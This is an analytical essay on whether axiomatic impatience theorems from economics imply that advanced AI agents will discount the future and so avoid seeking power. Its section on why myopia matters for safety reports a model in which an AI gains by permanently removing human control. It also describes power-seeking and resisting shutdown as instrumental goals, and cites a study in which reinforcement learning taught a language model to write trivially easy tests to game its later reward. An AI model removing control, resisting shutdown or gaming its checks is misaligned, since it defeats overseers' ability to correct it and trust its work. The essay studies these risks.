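# Whether axiomatic impatience theorems predict that advanced AI agents will be myopic

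## Reward streams, discounting and the meanings of myopia

Impatience theorems in economics show that if an agent's ranking of endless reward sequences satisfies certain axioms, it must favour earlier rewards over later ones, at least in some comparisons. Koopmans (1960) proved the best-known of these theorems in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. The theorems are relevant to artificial intelligence because many writers on AI risk expect capable AI agents to develop coherent preferences. If coherent preferences must satisfy Koopmans's axioms, advanced agents would discount the future, and an agent that cares little about the future has little use for long-run power. Whether this follows depends on what discounting amounts to and on what "myopia" means, since economists and AI researchers use the word differently.

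### Reward streams and discounting

A reward stream is a sequence of numbers (x₀, x₁, x₂, …), each measuring how good one period is for the agent. Economists usually write about programs of consumption and the utility each period's consumption yields, while AI researchers write about the rewards a system receives at each step, but the mathematics is the same.

The standard way to rank streams is by their discounted sum:

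V = x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + γ³x₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each period of delay. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call this the most widely used model of choice over time. It is also common in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the ordinary training objective as the expected sum of current and future rewards, with γ as an optional discount.

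Economists often quote a discount rate r instead, as a percentage per unit of time. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the conversion as γ = 1/(1+r). A rate of 5% a year corresponds to a yearly γ of about 0.952, and a rate of zero to γ = 1, which means no discounting.

Suppose an agent can have either 10 units of reward now and nothing afterwards, or 2 units in every period forever. With discount factor γ, a constant stream of x per period is worth x/(1−γ). If γ = 0.9, the stream is worth 20 and the agent takes it. If γ = 0.5, the stream is worth 4 and the agent takes the 10 units now. The agent is indifferent between the two options when γ = 0.8.

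The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the span of periods that carries most of the weight. It is 2 periods for γ = 0.5 and 10 periods for γ = 0.9. Rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.9, the first ten periods carry about 65% of the total weight and the first thirty about 96%. With γ = 1, there is no finite effective horizon, and the sum of rewards may not be finite. For example, 2 units per period forever and 1 unit per period forever both add up to infinity, although the former is plainly better.

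An agent may also give later rewards less weight because they may never arrive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that humans may shut down at each step with probability p. A reward t steps ahead then has weight γᵗ(1−p)ᵗ, as if the discount factor were γ(1−p). With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the combined factor is 0.9801, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. Only γ reflects pure time preference, which means giving a reward less weight merely because it comes later. Koopmans's theorem concerns pure time preference, because its streams carry no risk.

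### Impatience, tail-insensitivity and myopia

Economists have long used several words for caring less about the future, without clearly distinguishing them. Raut (1986), in *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces*, recounts that capital theorists discussed myopia under the names of impatience and discounting, that Koopmans wrote of "myopia or impatience", and that Peter Diamond introduced a related notion as "eventual impatience". If we include how AI researchers use these words, they refer to at least three different properties.

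An agent shows **impatience** if, at least for some reward streams, it prefers to have the better of two rewards earlier. Koopmans took the idea from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who had written of a preference for advancing the timing of satisfactions. With everything else equal, an impatient agent prefers 10 units today and 4 tomorrow to 4 today and 10 tomorrow. Impatience doesn't determine how strong this preference is. For an agent that maximises a discounted sum with discount factor γ, the difference is worth 6(1−γ) units. An agent with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.999 are both impatient, but the difference is worth 3 units to the first and 0.006 units to the second.

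**Tail-insensitivity** concerns the remote future. In the definition that Brown and Lewis (1978), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, gave for what they called weak myopia, an agent that prefers stream x to stream y goes on preferring x when y gains a constant bonus, provided that the bonus starts late enough. A stronger version allows any bounded bonus stream z. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, state it as follows, with ≻ for "is strictly preferred to" and Tₙ(z) for the stream that is zero up to period n and equal to z afterwards:

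If x ≻ y, then for every z there is a date N such that x ≻ y + Tₙ(z) for all n ≥ N.

The date N is chosen after the streams are given, so it can differ from one comparison to the next. A larger bonus, or a closer call between x and y, may push it later. The definition rules out a bonus that can overturn a preference however long it is delayed, but it does not set a single date after which nothing counts. Bleichrodt and colleagues use a similar condition, tail robustness, which they describe as the idea that a sufficiently remote future does not affect preference much.

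An agent can be impatient without being tail-insensitive. For example, it might rank streams by their discounted sum plus their long-run average reward. Swapping the rewards of two periods changes only the discounted sum, so this agent prefers to get the larger reward first. But adding one unit of reward to every period after the millionth raises the average by one unit, and the same is true after the billionth, so delaying the start never makes the addition negligible.

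AI safety researchers use **myopia** to mean choosing as if nothing mattered beyond the current step, episode or short period. Farquhar and colleagues describe myopic optimisation as maximising only the next action's reward, which they equate with γ = 0 or an effective horizon of one step. Some researchers allow a longer window and distinguish per-step myopia from per-episode myopia. For example, a system trained to win debates could plan ahead within a debate but give no weight to later ones.

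The terms can mislead even within this literature. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted agents would be safe, defines "time-limited myopic" agents as those with "a time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0, or total disregard of the future, whereas an economist would take the same phrase to mean γ = 1, or total patience. The essay also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, because a training process that rewards each step by itself need not produce an agent that thinks one step at a time. For example, Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained on one next token at a time still produce coherent paragraphs.

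Economic theory has a concept close to the safety researchers' notion of myopia. Andrade and colleagues define an N-blind agent as one that ignores everything after a fixed date N. Such an agent is indifferent between two streams that agree up to N, even if one turns catastrophic in the next period. When N is the current period, this is per-step myopia. Every N-blind agent is tail-insensitive, but not every tail-insensitive agent is N-blind, because its cutoff can depend on the streams being compared, with no upper limit on how late it falls.

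An agent with γ = 0.999 is both impatient and tail-insensitive, yet rewards thousands of periods away can still affect its preferences. It is impatient because it values a unit now at 1 and a unit next period at 0.999. It is tail-insensitive because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from period n onwards is worth at most 1,000 × 0.999ⁿ. Nothing that happens after about period 11,500 can therefore reverse a preference that the agent holds by a margin of 0.01. For a margin of 0.0001, the cutoff is about period 16,100.

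Yet this agent is far from myopic in the safety researchers' sense. The current period carries only 0.1% of the total weight it gives to present and future rewards, and a reward 1,000 periods away keeps about 37% of its value. The agent will give up one unit now to get three units 1,000 periods later. An agent with γ = 0 would refuse that trade however large the later reward.

### Why myopia matters for safety

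Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve whatever else it wants. The usual examples are acquiring resources and staying in operation, and both bring most of their benefits later. An agent indifferent to later periods therefore has little reason to gather resources for future use, or to resist a shutdown that would deprive it only of future rewards. Turner and colleagues, who have proved theorems about power-seeking in simple decision models, conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense (quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026).

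Saklakov's model gives a numerical example of the contrast. The AI receives a steady reward and can give up some reward once to remove human control permanently. In the model, this always succeeds. With γ = 0, the AI only loses by doing so. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying under control is worth about 50 steps' reward, while removing control is worth 99 steps' reward minus the amount given up. The AI therefore gains from removing control if it gives up less than about 49 steps' reward.

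Farquhar and colleagues tested the same idea by having a language model write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass, which made the second step's reward trivial to collect. When they optimised each step only for its own reward, and relied on an overseer's forecast of usefulness for foresight, the model did not learn the trick. They attribute this to the agent's indifference to the results it will get later. If some theorem guaranteed that indifference in every sufficiently rational agent, much of the worry about power-seeking AI would go away without anyone having to design agents that way.

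### From coherence to myopia

The inference from the impatience theorems to harmless AI agents needs five premises:

1. Capable agents are under pressure to have coherent preferences.
2. Coherent preferences over reward streams satisfy the axioms of the impatience theorems.
3. Agents whose preferences satisfy those axioms discount future rewards.
4. Agents that discount future rewards are myopic.
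5. Myopic agents do not pursue long-run instrumental goals.

Together they yield the conclusion that sufficiently capable AI agents will not seek power, resources or survival for the sake of the distant future.

The inference to myopia combines claims from different people. Its premise that agents face pressure towards coherence comes from arguments that an agent whose preferences violate certain axioms will accept choices that leave it worse off by its own lights. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up holding what it started with. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists these coherence arguments among the reasons people give for expecting AI systems with some goal-directedness to become more strongly goal-directed over time. Grace is setting out the case for worry there, and coherence usually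 figures in arguments that AI will be dangerous. The inference to myopia uses the same premise to argue against that danger.

According to HET Website, Koopmans took his inspiration from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had found axioms on preferences between lotteries that force an agent to maximise expected utility. Koopmans looked for axioms on preferences between infinite consumption paths that would do the same for discounted utility. Coherence arguments commonly appeal to axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so it is natural to suppose that Koopmans's axioms are requirements of coherence too. HET Website also treats the theorem as a defence of discounting against the complaint that impatience is just a taste economists have assumed.

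A commenter on the web forum LessWrong made a more direct case for discounting. The commenter was responding to the suggestion that agents discount only in practice, because their computable "pragmatic" utility functions only approximate an ideal one. The commenter replied that nothing keeps the ideal utilities finite unless the ideal function itself discounts. If the ideal utilities were infinite, good approximations to them would be infinite too, and an agent comparing infinities could not find the finite differences it needs in order to choose. The commenter concluded that discounting at the ideal level was inevitable, especially for agents that might live forever or that care about an endless future.

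A defender of discounting in a related thread illustrated the problem with a player who intends to play go in a coffee shop forever, gaining one unit for each win and losing one for each defeat. Each week-long course from the local professional subtracts 50 units and turns 1% of the player's losses into wins. That loss is finite and the extra wins never end, so a player who does not discount should take a course. By the same reasoning, the player should take another course every week after that, forever. The defender considers discounting the standard way to avoid this.

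Other participants thought infinity was a distraction. One pointed to the eventual heat death of the universe, said that discounting over billions of years would make no practical difference, and asked whether anyone really wanted to discount on a scale of a year, a century or ten thousand years. On this view, most discounting is instrumental. Agents favour the near future because they predict badly, have little influence over remote events and may die, so a machine that predicted better and lived longer would discount less. The inference from the impatience theorems leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about highly capable agents.

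The LessWrong defenders of discounting argued that rational agents discount, but they did not base this on Koopmans's axioms. Others have argued for the link from myopia to safety. *Open Problems with Myopia* presents as intuitive the idea that agents which never sacrifice utility now for utility later have no incentive to deceive, and then raises difficulties for it. Premise 4 connects the claim that agents discount to the claim that myopic agents are safe. The economists' vocabulary makes this premise sound almost true by definition, because Brown and Lewis called a property "myopic" that an agent with γ = 0.999 has.

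## What the impatience theorems prove

The third premise of the inference to myopia is that agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms discount future rewards. Several theorems support this mathematical claim, but they start from different axioms and reach conclusions of different strength. Some show only that, for some reward streams, the agent prefers to get the better of two rewards earlier. Others show that the agent ranks streams by a discounted sum of rewards with a constant factor γ. The difference is easiest to see if we start with an agent that adds up weighted rewards.

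### A weighted sum over an endless future

Suppose an agent values each stream by

V(x) = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where wₜ is a positive weight on period t. Suppose also that V is a finite number for every bounded stream, that is, every stream whose rewards stay between some fixed limits. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) is bounded, and its value is w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …, so the weights must have a finite sum. Equal weights are therefore impossible.

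Positive weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, so for any period s there is a later date after which every period weighs less than s. If an agent has to place two unequal rewards, one in period s and one in a period after that date, it prefers the better one in period s. This preference is a form of impatience, and it follows without assuming stationarity.

The weights must have a finite sum, but they can follow many different patterns. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.645. With these weights, the next period counts for only a quarter as much as the present one, but period 100 counts for about 98% as much as period 99. Another agent might give the first million periods equal weight and halve the weight in each period after that. This agent is indifferent to the order of rewards within the first million periods, yet its weights have a finite sum and it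 is impatient in the sense just derived.

Stationarity rules out both patterns. Write (a, x) for the stream that starts with a and continues with x, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". Stationarity requires that (a, x) ≽ (a, y) exactly when x ≽ y. To see what this does to the weights, compare two streams:

- The first has a reward of wₜ in period 0 and nothing afterwards.
- The second has a reward of w₀ in period t and nothing in any other period.

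Each is worth w₀wₜ, so the agent is indifferent. Now put an empty period in front of both. The first stream is then worth w₁wₜ and the second w₀wₜ₊₁. By stationarity the agent must still be indifferent, so

wₜ₊₁ / wₜ = w₁ / w₀

for every t. If we call this common ratio γ, the weights are w₀, w₀γ, w₀γ² and so on. Their sum is finite only if γ < 1. The agent is an ordinary discounter with a constant discount factor.

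The result depends on an infinite future. Over 1,000 periods, equal weights have a finite sum, so γ = 1 satisfies every condition. The result also depends on giving each stream a finite value, but an agent can rank 2 units forever above 1 unit forever without assigning a number to either. Finally, the formula for V assumes that the value of a stream is built up from single periods, which excludes an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, because no single period can change that average. The published theorems relax one or another of these assumptions.

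### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans did not assume a weighted sum. He started from a utility function U that assigns a number to each program of consumption for an infinite future, and he imposed five postulates on it. With a and b for what the agent consumes in the first period, and x and y for what follows, they are:

1. **Continuity.** Sufficiently small changes to a program change its utility by arbitrarily little. The distance between two programs is the largest difference between them in any one period.
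2. **Sensitivity.** The first period matters in at least one case: U(a, x) ≠ U(b, x) for some a, b and x.
3. **Non-complementarity.** If U(a, x) ≥ U(b, x), then U(a, y) ≥ U(b, y). Likewise, if U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y), then U(b, x) ≥ U(b, y).
4. **Stationarity.** U(a, x) ≥ U(a, y) if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y).
5. **Extreme programs.** There is a best program and a worst one.

HET Website considers stationarity the most debatable of the five postulates and illustrates it with apples. Under stationarity, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days. The postulate only requires the preference to be the same at every delay, whichever option the person prefers.

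The third and fourth postulates give utility a simple structure. By non-complementarity, the agent ranks first-period consumption in the same way whatever comes next, so it has a one-period utility u(a). By stationarity, the continuation matters only through its own utility. Hence there is a function W, increasing in both its arguments, such that

U(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = W(u(x₀), U(x₁, x₂, …)).

Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, call W the aggregator because it combines present utility with the utility of everything after it. For a discounted sum, W(u, U) = u + γU, but W can take many other forms.

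Even without a sum, some impatience follows. Let g be a good period and b a bad one. Let G be the program (g, b, g, b, …) and B the program (b, g, b, g, …). Each is the other with one period put in front: G = (g, B) and B = (b, G). Suppose that G were no better than B. Then

U(G) = W(u(g), U(B)) > W(u(b), U(B)) ≥ W(u(b), U(G)) = U(B).

This contradicts the supposition, so G must be better. An agent that satisfies the postulates prefers that an endless alternation of good and bad start with the good.

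The same reasoning covers a single swap. Take any continuation x that is at least as good as B and no better than G. Given continuity and the extreme programs, putting g and then b in front of x moves its utility towards that of G, and putting b and then g in front moves it towards that of B. So (g, b, x) is at least as good as x, and x is at least as good as (b, g, x). At least one of these preferences must be strict, because x cannot be equivalent to both G and B. The agent therefore prefers the good period first for any continuation in this range. Koopmans likewise derived impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs", without asserting it for all of them.

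The recursive form does not by itself imply impatience. Becker and Boyd give the example of an agent that judges a program by its worst period. Its preferences fit the form, with W equal to the smaller of its two arguments, but the agent is indifferent to swapping any two periods. Its preferences violate stationarity, because if the first period is bad enough, the agent is indifferent between two better continuations even if it strictly prefers one to the other when they are compared on their own.

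The five postulates also don't make the discount factor constant. Becker and Boyd discuss a utility function from the economist Larry Epstein that multiplies the utility of the continuation by e^(−u(a)), where u(a) is the positive utility of the present period. The agent therefore discounts the future more heavily when it is better off, with a discount factor of about 0.90 when present utility is 0.1 and about 0.37 when it is 1.

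### The further postulate behind constant discounting

To get from here to a discounted sum, Koopmans needed one more condition. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it initial-tradeoff independence. It requires that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what comes later:

(a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y).

Stationarity extends this condition to every pair of neighbouring periods, so utility becomes a sum with one constant discount factor. HET Website's informal derivation of the discounted sum doesn't state the condition as a postulate and instead assumes at that step that utility is additive.

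HET Website also rests the derivation on the intuition that two programs sharing their first period are less different overall than their continuations are on their own. A difference should therefore shrink when an identical period is put before it, which amounts to discounting. This intuition makes the result vivid, but the proof has to come from the postulates, because someone who does not discount would deny that the difference shrinks at all.

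Bleichrodt and colleagues also found gaps in the original theorem. Koopmans never specified which programs the preferences cover. If they cover every conceivable program, one-period utility must be bounded, which he had not intended. If utility had no upper limit, some program would have utility above 1/γᵗ in every period t. Every term of its discounted sum would then exceed 1, and the total would be infinite.

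The repaired theorem allows unbounded utility by restricting the programs to those equivalent to some constant program, and it adds tail robustness as an axiom. If the agent prefers a program to receiving β in every period, tail robustness requires that the preference still hold when β replaces the rest of the program from any sufficiently late date. The theorem also assumes a complete and transitive ranking, sensitivity to the first period, a mild form of continuity, stationarity and initial-tradeoff independence. Together, these conditions imply that the agent maximises a discounted sum with a factor strictly between 0 and 1. Conversely, every such discounter satisfies the axioms. If all programs are bounded, simple monotonicity can replace tail robustness.

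This is the strongest of the impatience theorems and the one that best fits premise 3. According to *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Koopmans's writings of 1964 and 1972 clearly show that he was uncomfortable with the result, so he does not seem to have thought it settled the question of discounting.

### Impatience without stationarity

Other theorists asked how much impatience remains without stationarity. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied two ways of measuring how close utility streams are. One is Koopmans's distance, the largest difference in any single period. The other is the product topology, in which a sequence of streams converges to a target stream if it converges in each period separately, no matter how slowly the later periods converge.

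If preferences are continuous in the product topology, impatience follows in two steps. By Pareto, one unit now and nothing afterwards is better than nothing at all. A stream whose only reward is one unit in period n approaches the stream of zeros as n grows, because the reward in any given period is zero once n has passed it. By continuity, one unit now must therefore be better than one unit in period n when n is large enough. The agent may still be indifferent to short delays.

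This argument fails with Koopmans's distance, since a stream with one unit in period n is a distance of 1 from the zero stream however large n is. Diamond nevertheless showed that no complete and transitive ranking of infinite streams can satisfy continuity, Pareto and anonymity together. So if such a ranking is continuous and responds to every improvement, it must treat some periods differently from others.

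In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed, without assuming continuity, that no function assigning a real number to each stream can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity. Their proof constructs more non-overlapping gaps in utility than the real line can contain. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. For each real number s between 0 and 1, let x(s) be the stream with a reward of 1 in every period n for which rₙ < s, and 0 in the others. Let y(s) be the same stream with its earliest 0 raised to 1. By Pareto, y(s) has higher utility than x(s), which leaves a gap between the two utilities. Now take a larger number s′. The stream x(s′) has a 1 wherever x(s) does, and infinitely many more. Move the extra 1 in y(s), if necessary, to one of those additional periods. By anonymity the utility stays the same, and by Pareto it is lower than that of x(s′). The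 gap for s therefore lies entirely below the gap for s′. This gives a separate gap for each of the uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1. But each gap contains a rational number, and there are only countably many of those, so the function cannot exist.

Diamond's result also follows from Basu and Mitra's argument, which differs from his own. Their argument requires a utility function, and Becker and Boyd show that a continuous, monotone ranking of reward streams has one when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each stream is equivalent to some constant stream (c, c, c, …), and c can serve as its utility.

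A failure of anonymity means only that some swap matters, and the agent might prefer to have the better reward later. The construction above also shows the direction of the preference. In y(s), the extra 1 sits in the earliest available period, so moving it always means delaying it. If delay never made such a stream worse, the gaps would again be separate and the same contradiction would follow. Therefore some y(s) becomes strictly worse when a reward is postponed, and the agent is impatient at that stream. This holds for all but countably many values of s, because uncountably many exceptions would lead to the same contradiction.

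Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra showed in 2007 that any utility function satisfying Pareto exhibits impatience at uncountably many reward streams. These streams can begin in any way, because even if the first million rewards are fixed arbitrarily, the construction still works on the remaining periods. *Impatience Implication of Weakly Paretian Orders* (Banerjee and Dubey, 2013) shows that there are uncountably many impatient streams even under a weaker form of Pareto and without assuming continuity. It also gives an example in which impatience is not generic under the weaker axiom, meaning that the set of streams where impatience fails is not topologically negligible. Impatience is generic again under a stronger sensitivity condition.

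Being impatient at uncountably many streams is still a much weaker condition than discounting at a constant rate. An agent is impatient at a stream if, for at least one pair of periods, it would object to putting the better reward later. The agent that weighs its first million periods equally has no time preference within those periods, but it is impatient at a great many streams because it objects to delays that reach far enough past the millionth period.

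Avoiding impatience is difficult even without a utility function. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007) that no utility function can preserve the overtaking criterion, which compares undiscounted running totals, whatever notion of distance one chooses. A ranking need not have a utility function, and complete rankings that satisfy Pareto and anonymity do exist. But in *Do All Constructive Strongly Monotone Inter-Temporal Orders Exhibit Impatience?* (2014), Banerjee and Dubey show that a ranking with strong monotonicity and no impatience at any infinite stream must be non-constructive. Mathematicians can prove that such a complete ranking exists, but cannot write down a rule that compares every pair of streams. An agent that ranks or faces only some pairs of streams does not need a complete ranking.

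### How the choice of distance limits the far future

None of the results so far directly concerns how much the remote future can count, which depends largely on the continuity axiom, and in particular on which streams it treats as close. Becker and Boyd credit Koopmans with first noticing that a continuity assumption contains an implicit assumption about myopia. The usual notions of distance agree only when the number of periods is finite.

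Economists also use the Mackey topology, which lies between Koopmans's distance and the product topology. For bounded streams, it multiplies the difference between two streams in each period by a multiplier, with the multipliers shrinking to zero over time, and takes the largest result. Streams approach a target if this number goes to zero for every such sequence of multipliers. Differences in the far future therefore count for less and less, but a difference that grows fast enough as it moves further into the future can still prevent convergence.

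Two tests separate the three notions. If a single unit of reward is postponed further and further, the stream approaches zero in both the Mackey and the product topology, but never gets any closer to zero by Koopmans's distance. If the reward also doubles with each period of delay, the stream approaches zero only in the product topology, where the size of a reward doesn't matter if it comes late enough.

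The effect on preferences is clearest for linear valuations, in which doubling every reward doubles the value and the value of two streams added together is the sum of their values. Each notion of continuity permits a different set:

- Under Koopmans's distance, a continuous linear valuation can have two parts. One is a weighted sum of rewards whose weights have a finite total. The other responds only to the long run, and no change to finitely many periods affects it.
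- Under the Mackey topology, the valuation must be a weighted sum with a finite total. The long-run part disappears.
- Under the product topology, only finitely many periods can have any weight.

Brown and Lewis proved a general version of the link that also covers nonlinear preferences. Among locally convex notions of closeness (a standard technical condition), the Mackey topology is the finest for which every continuous preference is tail-insensitive. Under a finer notion, fewer streams count as approaching one another, so continuity is easier to satisfy. Under any locally convex notion finer than the Mackey topology, an arbitrarily remote bonus can still overturn at least one continuous preference.

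Andrade and colleagues proved a corresponding result for the product topology, using a stronger property they call eventual blindness. A tail-insensitive agent keeps its preference when a fixed bonus is added to the less preferred stream, provided the bonus starts late enough. An eventually blind agent does so however much the bonus grows each time its start is postponed. The product topology is the finest locally convex topology that guarantees eventual blindness.

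An ordinary discounter need not be eventually blind. In an example from Andrade and colleagues, the agent's weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A permanent bonus that begins in period k+1 and pays 2ᵏ⁺¹ per period is worth exactly 1 to this agent, whatever k is. If the agent prefers one stream to another by less than 1, adding the bonus to the less preferred stream reverses the preference, however late the bonus starts. But if the agent's utility in each period cannot exceed a fixed limit, the same weights do make the agent eventually blind, because the most that a bonus can add shrinks toward zero as its start is delayed.

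These theorems show that a property of preferences is equivalent to a property of distance, but they give no reason to have either. Someone who assumes Mackey continuity has already assumed tail-insensitivity. Andrade and colleagues quote the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who wrote that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement".

### Chichilnisky's criterion

The earlier example of an agent that is impatient but not tail-insensitive, because it adds its long-run average reward to a discounted sum, belongs to a family of rankings that the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in 1996. Chichilnisky wanted a criterion for sustainable development under which neither the present nor the distant future could dictate every choice. With a weight θ between 0 and 1, it has the form

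C(x) = (1−θ)(x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …) + θL(x)

where L(x) measures the long run. The average reward over all periods can serve as L if the averages settle down. For streams whose averages never settle, Becker and Boyd describe a generalisation called a Banach limit, which assigns every bounded stream a long-run value between its eventual lows and highs.

This criterion satisfies Pareto. It is also continuous under Koopmans's distance, because changing every reward slightly changes both of its parts only slightly. An agent can therefore satisfy impatience, Pareto and continuity without being tail-insensitive.

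The axiom that Chichilnisky's criterion breaks is stationarity. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the two parts have equal weight, so that we can rank streams by their discounted sum plus their long-run average. The agent compares 7 units now and nothing afterwards with 2 units in every period:

| | Discounted sum | Long-run average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0, 0, 0, …) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, …) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
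| (0, 7, 0, 0, …) | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| (0, 2, 2, 2, …) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

It prefers the 7 units. But if an empty period is added to the start of both streams, it prefers the steady stream. The extra period halves the discounted part and doesn't change the long-run part, so the long run matters relatively more.

For linear valuations like this one, stationarity excludes the combination because putting an empty period in front multiplies the discounted part by γ and the long-run part by 1. This preserves every ranking only if the two factors are equal or one part is missing. The factors cannot be equal, because the weights on single periods must have a finite sum, which requires γ < 1. A valuation without the discounted part satisfies stationarity but violates sensitivity, because it depends only on the long run and ignores the first period. Only the plain discounted sum satisfies both axioms.

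In this setting, stationarity makes the discount factor constant and, together with sensitivity, rules out the separate concern for the long run that Koopmans's continuity would allow. Anyone who derives tail-insensitivity from the axioms must therefore defend either stationarity or a stronger form of continuity. Whether an agent harms itself by violating them is a different question.

### The theorems compared

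The results differ in what they assume about the ranking and in how much impatience they deliver.

| Result | What the agent ranks | Axioms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-sum argument | All bounded reward streams | Finite weighted sum with positive weights | Weights shrink to zero; with stationarity, they are powers of a constant γ < 1 |
| Koopmans | Consumption programs with a best and a worst | Continuity by largest difference, sensitivity, non-complementarity, stationarity | Impatience for broad classes of programs |
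| Bleichrodt and colleagues, completing Koopmans's further result | Programs with a finite discounted sum | Complete and transitive ranking, mild continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, initial-tradeoff independence, constant equivalents, tail robustness | Discounted sum with a constant γ < 1 |
| Diamond | Infinite utility streams | Complete and transitive ranking, Pareto, continuity | Anonymity fails; in the product topology, a unit now is better than a unit late enough |
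| Basu and Mitra | Infinite utility streams | Real-valued utility function, Pareto | Anonymity fails, even without continuity |
| Banerjee and Mitra | Infinite utility streams | Real-valued utility function, Pareto | Impatience at uncountably many streams |
| Brown and Lewis | Bounded consumption streams | Continuity in the Mackey topology | Tail-insensitivity |
| Andrade and colleagues | Bounded consumption streams | Continuity in the product topology | Eventual blindness |

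In every row, the agent ranks sure streams, meaning it knows what each option will bring in every period. No row fixes a discount rate. Where the conclusion is a constant γ, the axioms allow both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999999.

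## Coherence and the axioms that force discounting

The impatience theorems show what follows from the axioms but give no reason why an AI system would satisfy them. Premises 1 and 2 of the inference to myopia are meant to supply one, namely that capable agents face pressure to be coherent and that coherence requires satisfying the axioms. This pressure exists because incoherent agents risk losses, so it applies to an axiom only if violating that axiom exposes an agent to such a loss.

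### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets out the standard form of the argument. For preferences that violate some axiom, one finds a series of offers that leads an agent with those preferences to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know the whole series in advance, because an agent can lose to someone with better information without having faulty preferences.

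Foresight matters even in the simplest case, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it holds A, and an exploiter will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B at a small fee. An agent that looks ahead knows that if it traded for B, it would accept the last offer and end up with A minus the fee. It prefers C to A minus the fee, so it accepts the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C without paying anything.

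In Gustafsson's answer, the exploiter asks for the fee first. The agent can pay at once to keep A and hear no more offers. If it refuses, the exploiter offers B, and if it refuses again, C. At the last offer, the agent would take C over A. Knowing this, it would take B at the second offer to avoid ending up with C. At the start, it is therefore choosing between B and A minus the fee, and it prefers to pay, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

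### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Some kinds of time preference lead to the same sort of loss. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+t). This is a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. The agent can have 16 units on Tuesday or 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 units at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 units at 30/3 = 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it prefers to take the 16.

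An exploiter can charge the agent for switching back and forth. Suppose the agent starts with a claim to the 16 units. On Monday it pays 1 unit to exchange this claim for the 30 units on Wednesday, because 10 − 1 is more than 8. On Tuesday it pays half a unit to switch back, because 16 − 0.5 is more than 15. After both payments, it holds the same claim it started with.

An agent that foresees its change of mind will not pay for the first switch, but someone can still exploit it. Suppose it already holds the claim to 30 units and knows that on Tuesday it will be offered 16 units in exchange, for a fee of half a unit. It expects to accept, and on Monday it values the swap at 15.5/2 = 7.75. It will therefore pay 1 unit on Monday to have the offer withdrawn, because keeping the claim is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 to it. But it could have kept the claim for free by refusing the offer on Tuesday.

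Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, calls such payments precommitment and finds them throughout economic life. For example, people join savings clubs with poor returns, and Strotz gave up some interest by choosing to receive a salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine. Strotz also worked out when an agent will stick to its plans without binding itself. If the weight of a reward depends only on its delay t, the agent will do so in general only if that weight is kᵗ for some constant k. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

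This condition requires the discount factor to be constant but does not require it to be below 1. The same choice between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday looks as follows to different agents:

| Weights | Values on Monday | Values on Tuesday | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | Changes from 30 to 16 |
| γ = 0.5 | 8 and 7.5 | 16 and 15 | 16 on both days |
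| γ = 0.9 | 14.4 and 24.3 | 16 and 27 | 30 on both days |
| γ = 1 | 16 and 30 | 16 and 30 | 30 on both days |
| γ = 1.1 | 17.6 and 36.3 | 16 and 33 | 30 on both days |

An exploiter can make money from the hyperbolic discounter, but not from the agent with γ = 1, the agent with γ = 0.9, or one that cares more about later rewards than earlier ones. Strotz noted that training a person to be consistent might make their discount function "perhaps even constant". *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) likewise states Strotz's condition for any constant discount rate of zero or more.

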